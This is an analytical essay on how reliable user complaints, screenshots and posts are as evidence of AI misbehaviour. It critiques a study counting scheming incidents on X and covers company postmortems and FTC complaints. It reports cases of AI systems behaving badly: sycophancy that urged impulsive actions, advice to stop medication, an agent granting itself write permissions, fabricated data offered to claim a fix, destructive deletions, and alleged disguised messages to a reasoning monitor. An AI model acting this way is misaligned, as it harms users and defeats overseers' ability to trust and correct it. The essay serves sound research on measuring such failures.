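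A watermark doesn't prove that Claude composed the text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that text may carry a detectable mark even if Claude only proofread, formatted or translated it. If a user invented a confession and asked Claude to correct the spelling, the result could look like Claude's own words. Many researchers also can't check for a mark themselves. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* says the company is giving researchers access to detection first, and describes the technology as early, with "significant limitations".

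Small edits don't necessarily remove a watermark. *ByteMark* (2026) tested SynthID, a text watermark from Google, after deleting about 15% of the words or inserting a similar number of random tokens. A randomly chosen watermarked text still scored higher than a randomly chosen human-written one more than 95% of the time. But the edits can lower the scores of both kinds of text, so a detector with a fixed cut-off may miss more watermarked texts than this figure suggests.

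Rewriting damages a watermark much more. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (2026) found SynthID's watermark in only about 20% of marked texts, and the detector also flagged 5.4% of unmarked texts. Paraphrasing removed the watermark from 58 of the 59 texts where the detector had found it. A user who reports a reply in their own words has therefore almost certainly removed any watermark without meaning to.

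### AI-text detectors

General detectors look for signs of machine writing without a key or access to the original model. The best commercial ones are now accurate on long passages. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the June 2026 versions of three detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19. Each detector missed at most 1% of the passages that models wrote from a simple prompt. When the models imitated a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10%, 11% and 18%.

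Quotations in posts are usually far shorter. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested three open detectors on texts of 10 to 200 tokens. The table shows the results for the best of them, Binoculars, which compares how well two related models predict a text. The middle column uses a separate cut-off for each length, chosen to flag about 5% of human-written texts.

| Length in tokens | AI texts caught | Human texts flagged with the cut-off for 200 tokens |
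|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.5% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 21.6% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 29.3% | 19.1% |
| 200 | 59.1% | 6.8% |

The last column shows the effect of applying a cut-off designed for long texts to a short one. Averages over a few tokens vary more, so more human texts cross the cut-off by chance. Another open detector, RADAR, did even worse in *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026). It appeared to improve on 50-word texts, catching 74% of the machine-written ones, but it also flagged 61% of the human ones.

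Some commercial detectors may do better. Jabarian and Imas reported in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025) that Pangram made almost no errors, even on passages of 50 words or fewer. This is a reason to prefer Pangram to the open tools for short quotations, although a researcher should first test the current version on short texts of known origin. Epoch AI warns that companies can update detectors without notice, so researchers should record which version they use.

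Some edits make a model's text much harder to detect than others. When Radvand and colleagues used a small substitute model to detect text from other models, they caught 82.5% of unedited texts with a false alarm rate of 5%. Misspellings reduced this to 79.8% and deleting articles such as "the" to 74.4%, but swapping words for synonyms reduced it to 48.6%. Models tend to choose probable words, and a synonym is often less probable than the word it replaces.

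Complaints also commonly involve the reverse problem, a person's text with a model's edits. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which the researchers asked Gemini 3 Flash to improve the prose of published abstracts. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved abstracts from 2013–15 and 80% of those from 2023–25, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Neither had flagged any of the 2013–15 originals. When the researchers ran AI rewrites through Undetectable AI, a program designed to evade detectors, both detectors caught fewer than 5% of them. Jabarian and Imas had found Pangram robust to such programs a year earlier, so either the evasion tools have improved or this one is unusually effective.

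A detector of machine-written text may flag a user's own sentence because a chatbot polished it, or miss a model's sentence because the user changed a few words. Even a correct result shows only that a machine wrote the text, not which model wrote it or what the user had asked.

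## How selection shapes data made of complaints

Researchers can check a single reply by authenticating it or rerunning the prompt, but many studies count complaints and compare the totals between models or months. Even if every complaint is true, the totals still depend on who noticed a failure, who chose to write about it and what the researcher searched for.

### What goes into a count of reports

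A report enters a dataset only if someone uses the model, the model misbehaves, the user notices, the user posts about it, and the researcher's search finds the post. The expected number of reports is therefore a product:

expected reports = *N* × *r* × *n* × *p* × *s*

*N* is the number of interactions, and *r* is the rate of the behaviour, the only term that measures how often the model misbehaves. The term *n* is the chance that the user notices the behaviour, *p* is the chance that a user who noticed will post about it, and *s* is the chance that the search finds the post.

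Suppose two models each have a million sessions. To keep the example simple, users notice every failure and the search finds every post.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 500 |
| Share of failures that users post | 2% | 8% |
| Reports | 20 | 40 |

The reports make B look twice as bad as A, when it is actually half as bad. A significance test wouldn't catch this mistake. If the two models had the same expected number of reports, a split at least as uneven as 20 to 40 would occur by chance only a little over 1% of the time, so the test would support the wrong conclusion, and ten times as much data would strengthen that support.

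A fourfold difference in posting could have ordinary causes. B might be new, or popular with programmers who spend the day on X, while most of A's users are accountants who don't.

*N* rises with use. When OpenAI investigated complaints about its coding agent Codex in October 2025, it found that more people were using Codex, and using it more often, so complaints would have increased even if Codex had not changed.

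Users notice some failures more easily than others. A user soon discovers a deleted database, but the writer of the lease post discovered the missing fee only by reading page 11, and someone who never reads that page won't know to report the problem. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) points out that people notice a drop in quality more easily when they work with a tool interactively. The same fault in an overnight job could go unreported for weeks.

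Novelty and anger both make people more likely to post. A bizarre reply makes a less interesting story once many people have had one like it, so reports can dwindle while the behaviour continues. Anger lasts longer than novelty, especially among people who pay for the product and lose a day's work. A lawyer, nurse or bank employee who sees a serious failure may be barred by confidentiality from posting the conversation, so public reports probably overrepresent hobby projects and personal chats.

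Shaffer Shane and colleagues collected only posts that mentioned AI, contained a word for scheming or a strong reaction, and included an image or a shared link, so their search can miss a great deal. Keywords can also bring in the wrong complaints. In spring 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, felt "gaslit" by the company's response to their problems. A search for "Claude" and "gaslit" would find those posts, even though the users were accusing the company, not the model.

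News coverage can raise all three chances at once. Readers learn what to look for, expect an audience if they find it, and describe it in the articles' words, which are often the researcher's search terms. If coverage raises each chance by half, the number of complaints the researcher finds rises by a factor of 1.5³, or about 3.4, with no change in the model.

### How drug regulators handle the same problem

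Doctors and patients who suspect that a medicine caused harm can report it to a regulator. This spontaneous reporting has the same weaknesses as a collection of posts. Britain's version is the Yellow Card scheme, which Shaffer Shane and colleagues cite as a precedent for learning from reports when nobody can guarantee that each one is reliable. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long used the FAERS database. Fiscus, in *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*, reports that a broader system, AEMS, replaced it on March 11, 2026. Lakhan (2026), in *Early Evaluation of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Adverse Event Monitoring*, analysed more than 32 million records.

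The FDA warns users of AEMS that it has not verified the reports, that many are duplicates or incomplete, and that a report doesn't establish that the drug caused the event. The patient's disease or another drug might have caused it. The FDA also says the reports can't be used to estimate how often an event occurs. According to Fiscus, a notice on the public dashboard adds that the data alone can't show whether a rate has changed over time or differs between products. Those are the two comparisons people most often want to make with complaints about chatbots.

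Sales figures would supply part of the missing denominator, but they wouldn't correct for under-reporting. Doctors may not suspect the drug, may consider the reaction too familiar to report, or may not have time. Suppose a million people take a drug and the regulator receives 50 reports of liver injury. Those 50 reports could mean 500 people were injured, if one case in ten is reported, or 5,000, if one in 100 is.

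Regulators therefore ask instead whether a reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug, a method called disproportionality analysis. The numbers in the table are invented.

| | Reports of liver injury | Reports of other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Drug X | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 |
| All other drugs | *c* = 2,000 | *d* = 198,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio compares the two shares:

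PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)] = 0.04 / 0.01 = 4

The reporting odds ratio is similar:

ROR = (*a* × *d*) / (*b* × *c*) ≈ 4.1

Liver injury is four times as common in reports about Drug X as in reports about other drugs, so its proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 4. One common rule of thumb treats a PRR of at least 2, based on at least three reports, as a signal, usually with a statistical test as well. A signal is a reason to investigate. The FDA publishes lists of signals under the title *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*.

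The ratio cancels out some kinds of selection. If Drug X is new and doctors report all its reactions twice as often, *a* and *b* both double and the PRR is still 4. But it doesn't correct for publicity about a single reaction. If a television programme about Drug X and the liver triples the liver reports to 120, the PRR rises to about 11, though the drug is no more dangerous than before. The ratio can also hide a problem. If Drug X caused many other reactions, and *b* were 3,960, the PRR would be 1 and the liver reports would look normal.

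A researcher could calculate the same ratio for chatbots, for example by comparing the share of complaints about each model that mention invented file contents. This requires collecting complaints of every kind, because a dataset built by searching for words such as "lied" and "schemed" has numbers for *a* and *c* but not for *b* and *d*. Drug regulators also have advantages that researchers working from forum posts lack, such as standard names for reactions and manufacturers legally required to pass on reports.

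### Faults behind complaints about Claude

AI companies occasionally investigate a wave of complaints and publish what they find, which lets outsiders compare the complaints with internal data.

In August and early September 2025, many users wrote that Claude's replies had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) confirmed this and attributed it to three bugs in the systems that run the models. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, a second put odd characters or broken code into some replies, and the third made the system choose lower-quality output too often.

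Users were right that something was wrong, but some also accused Anthropic of deliberately weakening its models to cope with demand. The company denied ever doing so. Three bugs are enough to explain the problem, although outsiders have only Anthropic's word about its motives.

The complaints were much less useful for finding the causes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) says that the bugs overlapped and had different symptoms, which produced a confusing mix of reports. The routing bug at first affected only 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, too few to stand out from ordinary bad replies, though it affected 16% in the worst hour.

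Those percentages understate how many people had trouble. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have about a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message. But follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users got repeated bad replies and others got none.

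The rate of misrouting also varied by platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's cloud service and affected fewer than 0.0004% of requests on Google's. A programmer who used Claude through Google could have sincerely believed that the people complaining were imagining the problem.

Anthropic's first figures were also vague. Its September 9 notice in *Model output quality* (2025) described the Sonnet 4 problem as affecting "a small percentage" of requests, with a greater impact from August 29. That was true for most of the month, but few readers would have guessed 16%. Three days later, the company added that the second bug had also affected an older model, Opus 3.

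### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next spring, many users made similar complaints about Claude Code. Fortune reported that some subscribers had cancelled and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problem to three changes.

| In effect, 2026 | Change | Result |
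|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium | Replies seemed less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | A bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools |
| April 16 to 20 | A new instruction told Claude to keep its text short | The quality of its code fell |

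Users accurately described the forgetfulness and repetition that the reasoning bug would cause. Separately, they complained that they were reaching their usage limits too quickly. Anthropic believes the bug caused this too, because deleting the reasoning forced the system to process more text from scratch.

Users who concluded that Anthropic had replaced or retrained the model had weaker evidence, because the changes were in the software around it and the API was unaffected. A sceptic who reran a user's prompt through the API would have found nothing wrong and might have dismissed a valid complaint. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* notes that users have made such complaints since 2023, and that the cause has often been the tooling rather than the model.

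Users who claimed the decline was intentional had a better case than in 2025. Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, but it had deliberately lowered the default reasoning level to reduce delays, after its own tests found slightly lower intelligence at that setting. The company explained the change in the app and let users reverse it. A user who wrote "they turned it down to make it faster" would have been correct.

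Anthropic's internal tests did not initially reproduce the problems, partly because two unrelated experiments interfered with attempts to reproduce the reasoning bug. Finding that bug's cause took over a week. The instruction about shorter text had passed several weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop on one of them. Normal results on its own tests were therefore a poor reason for Anthropic to doubt users. It credited users who submitted feedback through the app or posted "specific, reproducible examples" with helping it find the faults. Their examples helped more than the volume of complaints, which Anthropic had at first struggled to distinguish from normal variation.

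### Complaints that OpenAI could only partly explain

Some waves of complaints don't have a clear cause. After OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025, users increasingly reported that Codex was performing worse. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that a dedicated team found no single large fault that could explain a steady decline. It did find several small ones, including some older hardware that performed slightly worse and a bug that sometimes made the model switch languages mid-sentence. Users had reported the language switching accurately, but the team estimated that it affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

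Another cause was a change in how people used the product. When a conversation grows too long, Codex summarises it and continues from the summary. More sessions were growing that long, and tests confirmed that each summary made performance worse. A user could therefore see a real decline even if the model had not changed.

Users also wrote that Codex had become slower, but OpenAI's measurements showed that response times had improved. The team read examples users had submitted and found the model retrying tasks with longer and longer waiting times. Those users' tasks could have taken longer even though the average response time had improved.

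The investigation missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by the programmer johnzfitch, describes a fault that entered Codex on October 1, 2025, and was still there when OpenAI published its conclusions on October 31. In January 2026, johnzfitch reported it with a cause, a way to reproduce it and measurements, and OpenAI had a fix the next day. This fault can't explain complaints from September, but it shows that a company can spend a week searching its own systems and miss something an outsider later finds.

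While investigating a different complaint, OpenAI found a verbal habit that nobody had reported. In November 2025, users found the new GPT-5.1 oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI began checking for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins in replies asked to include the word "goblin". OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the word's use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's release. A single goblin is harmless and easy to overlook, so few users would have had a reason to report one. No individual user could have seen the increase, which OpenAI found by counting the word across all conversations.

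### A fault that many users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes replies that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company added corrective instructions to the system prompt on the night of April 27 and began restoring the old version on April 28.

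Before the release, OpenAI had given the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those results and most of the automated tests looked good. A few expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' response and released it.

Complaints can also miss harmful replies that users like. Someone who enjoys a flattering reply has no complaint to make and may give it a thumbs-up. The update also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably encouraged the sycophancy. A rating system can therefore count a harmful reply as a success, and a low number of complaints doesn't show that users are safe.

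The people who complained were right about the change, but they couldn't report its effect on people who were pleased with it, such as someone who was encouraged to make a bad decision and agreed. OpenAI's account doesn't give the share of replies that were sycophantic, so outsiders can't tell whether the widely shared examples were typical. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, but readers can't calculate a failure rate from that without a count of failures.

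### Complaints to the Federal Trade Commission

Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* covers a year's complaints about ChatGPT to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Gizmodo obtained the 93 complaints through a public records request. Some were about subscriptions that were hard to cancel, or about fake ChatGPT sites run by scammers. Others described bad advice about feeding a puppy and cleaning a washing machine, and several described delusions or severe distress.

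Dividing the 93 complaints by ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users, a figure the article also mentions, would not give a meaningful rate. The complaints include billing disputes and cover a year, while the user count is worldwide and covers a single week. Most people who have a bad experience with a chatbot would probably never think of writing to a US regulator. The FTC's fraud data has the same underreporting problem. In The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*, an agency official explains that reported losses are only a fraction of actual losses because many victims don't report them.

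A mother in Utah complained on behalf of her son, who was having a delusional breakdown. According to the complaint, ChatGPT was advising him not to take his medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. The complaint calls her "the consumer", which suggests that someone else wrote down her account. ChatGPT's words may have passed through the son, the mother and a complaint handler, so a coder should treat them as paraphrase.

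Reports by relatives are still valuable, because a person in a delusional state may not recognise the problem. But they over-represent people whose families know what they type, and a relative who sees one alarming screen may not have seen the rest of the conversation. The mother had also looked for a way to contact the company and hadn't found a phone number, so better customer service could reduce the number of FTC complaints without making the chatbot safer.

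One person reported that ChatGPT "admitted it was programmed to deceive users", which is evidence that ChatGPT said this but not that it was programmed that way. A complaint from Washington State is presented as testimony "from within the system itself", so a chatbot may have written at least part of it. Gizmodo couldn't verify the complaints because the FTC had removed identifying details.

FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools* covers about 200 complaints against several AI companies. A few people complained about the wrong firm because they had confused cryptocurrency services with Elon Musk's company xAI. One person was so shocked by an exchange after a son's funeral that they deleted every conversation and the app, keeping only screenshots. Users may be most likely to delete the conversations that upset them most.

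In one of the complaints FedScoop (2025) published in full, the writer claims that a model disclosed the names of their infant grandsons without having been given them, and that the names possibly came from the dark web. The writer may have seen a real disclosure but guessed wrongly at its source. ChatGPT's memory feature, for instance, can bring up a name the user typed months earlier.

An FTC spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency uses these complaints to decide where to direct its investigators and to warn consumers about trends, much as drug regulators use signals. The agency doesn't try to calculate rates from the complaints.

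### Samples that don't begin with a complaint

A researcher who wants to estimate how often a model fails needs conversations that were collected for some reason other than having gone wrong. Each way of collecting them has its own bias.

People can donate their full chat histories by exporting them from their accounts. These include dull conversations as well as dramatic ones, so posting habits and keywords no longer affect which conversations are collected. But people still choose whether to donate, and they can delete chats first. If 5% of users have had a disturbing conversation and are three times as likely as others to volunteer, about 14% of donors will have had one. Researchers can reduce this bias by recruiting people for a general study of chatbot use, without mentioning failures. They should also record how many people refuse.

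If users consent in advance to let someone record or inspect their conversations, the consented logs include conversations in which they noticed nothing wrong. However, people who know a researcher will read their chats may avoid medical, sexual or work-related topics. If users send a log only after a problem, it is better evidence of that problem than a complaint alone, but no better for calculating how often the problem occurs. OpenAI's improved feedback command for Codex collected logs this way. It let engineers trace a faulty conversation to the exact hardware that had processed it, and the team was soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day, all of which users had selected.

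A random panel, whose members are chosen by chance and then followed, avoids volunteers as far as possible. The main difficulty is that failures cluster. If a behaviour occurs only with a feature that 1% of people use, a panel of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them, however many conversations each person supplies. A panel of 1,000 would usually include between four and 16 such users, so its estimate could easily be off by half. Companies can draw much larger samples. But a sample can still mislead if the researcher measures the wrong thing, as when OpenAI tried the GPT-4o update with a small group of users and measured whether they liked the replies.

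Provider statistics, which companies calculate from their own records, can cover every conversation, and they reveal clusters that a panel might miss. OpenAI found that the "Nerdy" personality, one of several styles users could select, accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Mentions were therefore about 78 times as frequent per response in Nerdy as elsewhere. A sample with no Nerdy users would give an overall frequency about a third of the true value.

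The drawback is that the company decides what to count and what to publish. The 175% rise in goblins is relative, so without the starting frequency a reader can't tell whether they appeared in one reply in 100 or one in a million. Privacy rules can also limit what a company sees. According to Anthropic's 2025 postmortem, its engineers have restricted access to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, which slowed the search for the bugs. Outsiders can ask a company for its definition, numerator, denominator and dates, but they usually can't check the answers.

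If none of these is available, a researcher can use a comparison series, a count of complaints about something unrelated over the same period. Suppose the login pages of Models A and B fail equally often, and the search finds 50 login complaints about A and 200 about B. B's users evidently complain four times as readily. Dividing A's 20 failure reports by 50 gives 0.4, and dividing B's 40 by 200 gives 0.2, which correctly makes B half as bad as A.

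The correction works only if the same habits affect both kinds of complaint. If B's users post more about strange replies but not about login trouble, the login complaints won't show it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared a 4.9-fold rise in scheming incidents with a 1.3-fold rise in negative posts about AI in general. This comparison accounts for people complaining more about AI, but not for a growing interest in scheming itself, which could make users look harder for it and take more screenshots. A closer comparison would be another surprising behaviour that people like to screenshot, such as a chatbot insisting on the wrong year.

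## Studies that rely on screenshots and posts

Shaffer Shane and colleagues, at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, wrote *Scheming in the wild* partly to answer a criticism of laboratory research. Experiments had shown that AI models can deceive people, but critics replied that the experiments were contrived and that some practically invited the model to misbehave. Evidence from ordinary use would avoid this problem, but outsiders can't read AI companies' logs, so the researchers used posts on X.

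The researchers define scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, meaning goals that differ from what the user or developer intends. They also count "scheming-related" behaviour, which can be covert or misaligned without being both, such as an agent openly deleting a file against instructions, so not all of the study's 698 incidents are cases of scheming. The researchers also say it is difficult to establish scheming conclusively in any single incident.

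### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The researchers collected posts from October 12, 2025 to March 12, 2026, using more than 1,000 keywords, most of them variations on 175 base terms. Some terms, such as "gradient hacking", are jargon that few ordinary users would know. Others, such as "lie", "mess" and "problem", appear in complaints about almost anything. A post with none of these could still qualify if it showed a strong reaction, such as "yikes" or a skull emoji. Every post also had to mention AI and include an image or a shared chat link.

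A search this wide brings in mostly irrelevant posts, and three further steps removed them.

| Step | What made the decision | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Keywords | 3,391,950 posts |
| Screening | A cheap, fast language model, told to keep borderline posts | 183,420 posts |
| Scoring | Claude Opus 4.6, told to be conservative | 895 posts that scored 5 or more out of 9 |
| Merging duplicates | Text-matching software, then a review of the larger groups | 698 incidents |

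The abstract calls the 183,420 posts "transcripts", which could suggest that the researchers had records of that many conversations. The paper's glossary more accurately describes them as reports that "may or may not be credible". Only about one in 205 posts later scored 5 or more.

Claude Opus 4.6 extracted the text from each post's images and scored the post on the strength and credibility of its evidence. The table summarizes the scoring guide and gives the number of incidents at each qualifying score.

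| Score | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Irrelevant, or clearly an ordinary error, a joke or deliberate misuse | Not counted |
| 2 | A claim without supporting evidence | Not counted |
| 3–4 | Some evidence, but an innocent explanation remains plausible | Not counted |
| 5 | A clear transcript or screenshot that fits scheming-related behaviour better than an ordinary error, but with partial evidence, minor behaviour or some doubt about credibility | 516 |
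| 6 | Strong, credible evidence of behaviour that is limited in scope or severity | 152 |
| 7 | Strong, verifiable evidence that would concern a sceptical expert | 29 |
| 8 | As for 7, but more severe, more strategic, or both misaligned and covert | 1 |
| 9 | Unambiguous evidence of serious, strategic and covert behaviour | 0 |

Nearly three-quarters of the incidents scored exactly 5. If the researchers had required a 6, they would have reported 182 incidents instead of 698.

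The scale also combines how believable the evidence is with how serious the behaviour is. A 5 can mean a well-documented but trivial incident or a more serious one with doubtful evidence, so a researcher who wants only the believable cases can't select them by score. Separate ratings for credibility and severity would have solved this. The model did rate harm separately, but not authenticity.

The published examples vary in how easily they can be checked. In one, a Gemini agent edited a settings file on GitHub, changing "contents: read" to "contents: write", which gave it permission to alter the project. A change like that normally leaves a record in the project's history. In another example, which the paper lists under power-seeking, an agent recommended a design with itself at the centre. When the user confronted it, the agent attributed the advice to a "control bias". A leading question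 can produce this kind of confession, and no log could confirm that it was true. A third agent claimed that a bug was fixed and then made up data to support the claim, "so you'd stop being angry". It would be possible to check whether the data was false, but not whether the agent had that motive.

### How the study deals with false reports

Shaffer Shane and colleagues identify four ways a report could mislead them, and their scoring instructions address each one.

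| Risk | Precaution |
|---|---|
| The transcript is fake | Filter out jokes, memes, scams and promotions, and assess whether the evidence is plausible |
| The user exaggerates or misdescribes real output | Lower the score if the context is unclear or prompting could explain the behaviour |
| The model made an ordinary mistake | If in doubt, treat the behaviour as a mistake |
| The behaviour came from an experiment | Label experiments, and leave them out of the count |

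These precautions should remove many bad reports, especially obvious jokes. But all four rely on a language model that sees only the post. A careful forger tries to make the evidence plausible, which is what the model checks for. In the SynCred-Bench tests of fake images, Claude Opus 4.6 detected only 46% of the fake chat windows and web pages, even though its task was to find fakes.

The model also didn't follow its instructions perfectly. It was supposed to give a score of 0 to any post without a transcript, but one of the published examples, a post about an agent that released malicious software packages, has no transcript. The researchers point this out and consider the email exchange in the post authentic.

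The paper acknowledges that some inauthentic reports probably remain, and recommends giving priority to shared links, which it regards as impossible to fake. The researchers looked for further evidence of some incidents, but this wasn't always possible. One screenshot appeared to show Claude sending disguised text to a second model that summarises its reasoning for users. The paper presents this as potential evidence of a new behaviour, but says nobody can verify the transcript. The screenshot is a reasonable basis for an experiment, but the behaviour shouldn't count as observed until someone reproduces it.

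### What 52 posts can validate

To test the scoring, the researchers had two experts rate 52 posts and compared their ratings with those of nine language models. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which treats a three-point disagreement as nine times as serious as a one-point disagreement. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.70. Of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6 agreed most closely with the experts' consensus, at 0.77.

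Agreement between the model's ratings and the experts' is good evidence that the model reads posts much as the experts do. It isn't evidence that the posts are true, because the experts also saw only the text and images. MIT's AI Incident Tracker also compares machine ratings with expert ratings, and it has the same limitation because both are based on descriptions of incidents.

Weighted kappa also penalizes a disagreement between 4 and 5 only slightly, even though that one point determines whether a post counts as an incident.

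The biggest difficulty is that the study searched for something rare among a very large number of posts. Call a report unfounded if the behaviour it describes didn't happen, was requested by the user or was an ordinary mistake. Suppose that about 182,500 of the screened posts were unfounded, and that 0.2% of those still scored 5 or more:

182,500 × 0.002 = 365

Those 365 posts would make up 41% of the 895, although the model had correctly rejected 99.8% of the unfounded reports.

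A test with 52 posts can't detect an error rate that low. Even if all 52 were unfounded, there would be only about a 10% chance that any would pass. The researchers would have needed about 1,500 unfounded posts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one pass. They also picked the 52 to cover different behaviours, so the sample doesn't represent the posts the model had to sort.

The 0.2% is an assumption, and the true figure could be close to zero. It can't be much above 0.49%, because that is the share of all screened posts that scored 5 or more. But at 0.49%, almost all of the 895 would be unfounded.

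Checking a random sample of the 895 reports would be more informative. The researchers could choose 100, ask the posters for the full conversations and logs, and count how many reports those records support. If 40 proved unfounded, they could estimate that between 30% and 50% of the 895 were. Some posters wouldn't reply, and their cases would have to be reported as unknown, but even an incomplete check would compare some of the reports with the original records.

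### One event, many posts

The researchers were right to merge duplicates. Without merging, a single event, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted a user's emails, would have made up an eighth of the dataset (112 of 895 posts).

The software grouped posts for which the scoring model had written similar short summaries, then merged groups that mentioned the same product and type of action within 60 days. This method can split a single event if two people describe it differently, and it may combine separate events if two users suffer the same kind of failure. For example, the software had combined six unrelated cases of Claude deleting data, which the later review separated.

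The review also counted five posts about the coding service Replit as separate incidents, with less justification. According to the paper's own descriptions, one post reported the deletion of a production database, another reported the same deletion later, two concerned a wiped codebase, and the fifth summarized destructive actions by several companies' agents. The first four posts describe only two events.

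The database deletion probably also happened before the study period. The paper dates it October 21, but the details it gives, more than 1,200 executive records and a code freeze, match the database that Jason Lemkin lost in July 2025. If this is the same incident, October 21 is the date of a post retelling it.

A few mistakes like these make little difference to a total of 698. They matter more for the monthly trend, because an increase in retellings can look like an increase in new failures. The paper also lists Claude Opus 4.6 as the software used for "manual review", so it is unclear how much of the review people did themselves.

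### The 4.9-fold rise

The study's most widely reported result is that monthly incidents rose from 65 at the start of the period to 319 at the end, a 4.9-fold increase. The number of reports depends on use, noticing, posting and searching as well as on the models' behaviour, so modest changes in several of these can multiply into a large one. Suppose people used agents twice as much, were 1.5 times as likely to post about a failure, and wrote posts that the search and scoring were 1.6 times as likely to pick up:

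2 × 1.5 × 1.6 = 4.8

That would produce nearly the whole increase with no change in how often the models misbehave.

These figures are invented, but each change is plausible. Companies released several new agents and models during the five months, including OpenClaw, Claude Opus 4.6 and new versions of Codex. The story of the deleted emails went viral in the final month, which may have prompted more posts. If users also began to attach clearer screenshots, more of their posts would score 5.

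Shaffer Shane and colleagues argue that changes in posting don't fully explain the rise. Over the same period, the number of posts that passed screening rose only 1.7-fold, from 31,159 to 53,449 a month. The share of those posts that scored 5 or more tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%. They also fitted a regression to the daily counts and found growth of about 47% a month. After they adjusted for the volume of scheming-related posts and of negative posts about AI, the growth was smaller but still statistically significant. Their published coefficient implies growth of about 27% a month.

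This makes it unlikely that people were simply talking more about AI. But dividing 4.9 by 1.7 leaves a factor of 2.9, which is less than the factor of 3.2 that greater use and clearer screenshots would together contribute in the invented example.

The comparison series also has a weakness. Fewer than 1% of the posts that passed screening scored 5, so the growth of the series mostly reflects vague worries, jokes and complaints about ordinary errors. The people who write those posts may not be the programmers who post screenshots of an agent deleting a folder. If programmers' use of agents grew faster than general chatter about AI, incidents would grow faster than the comparison series even if each agent behaved as before.

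The significance tests can't distinguish more misbehaviour from more use. One gave a *p*-value of 5.2 × 10⁻¹², so random variation is not a realistic explanation for the higher daily counts.

The researchers say much the same. They list more capable models, wider adoption, changes in reporting and changes in the models' propensities as possible causes, and say their method can't reliably track propensity over time. They value the data mainly for generating hypotheses, finding real examples of behaviour already seen in experiments, and identifying sudden increases worth investigating. They compare this to aviation, where reports of near misses can reveal a problem before a crash.

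They also argue that the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than their count, because many users don't recognise a failure, don't post about it or aren't allowed to. This is probably right even if hundreds of the reports are unfounded, given how many people use these products. But the count supports the claim of a rise only if the share of incidents that went unreported stayed about the same throughout the period.

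### The Observatory's later counts

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience continues this work through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK's AI Security Institute funds. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the Observatory recorded 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, a 94% increase. In the 30 days to August 7 it recorded 338, or 11.3 a day, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March.

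The earlier study found 319 incidents in the 32 days to March 12, an average of 10.0 a day. The average was 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July, so July's rate was nearly double June's but about the same as in late winter.

If these numbers tracked the models' behaviour, and use of agents did not move the same way, misbehaviour per user must have fallen by about half in the spring and then doubled within a month. That could happen when companies replace their models, but a few viral stories or a change in the Observatory's search could produce the same pattern in the numbers. The content of the reports may be the Observatory's strongest evidence of a change. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that a growing proportion are in the higher severity categories, although most incidents caused no significant harm. That proportion could be growing partly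 because people get used to minor failures and stop posting about them.

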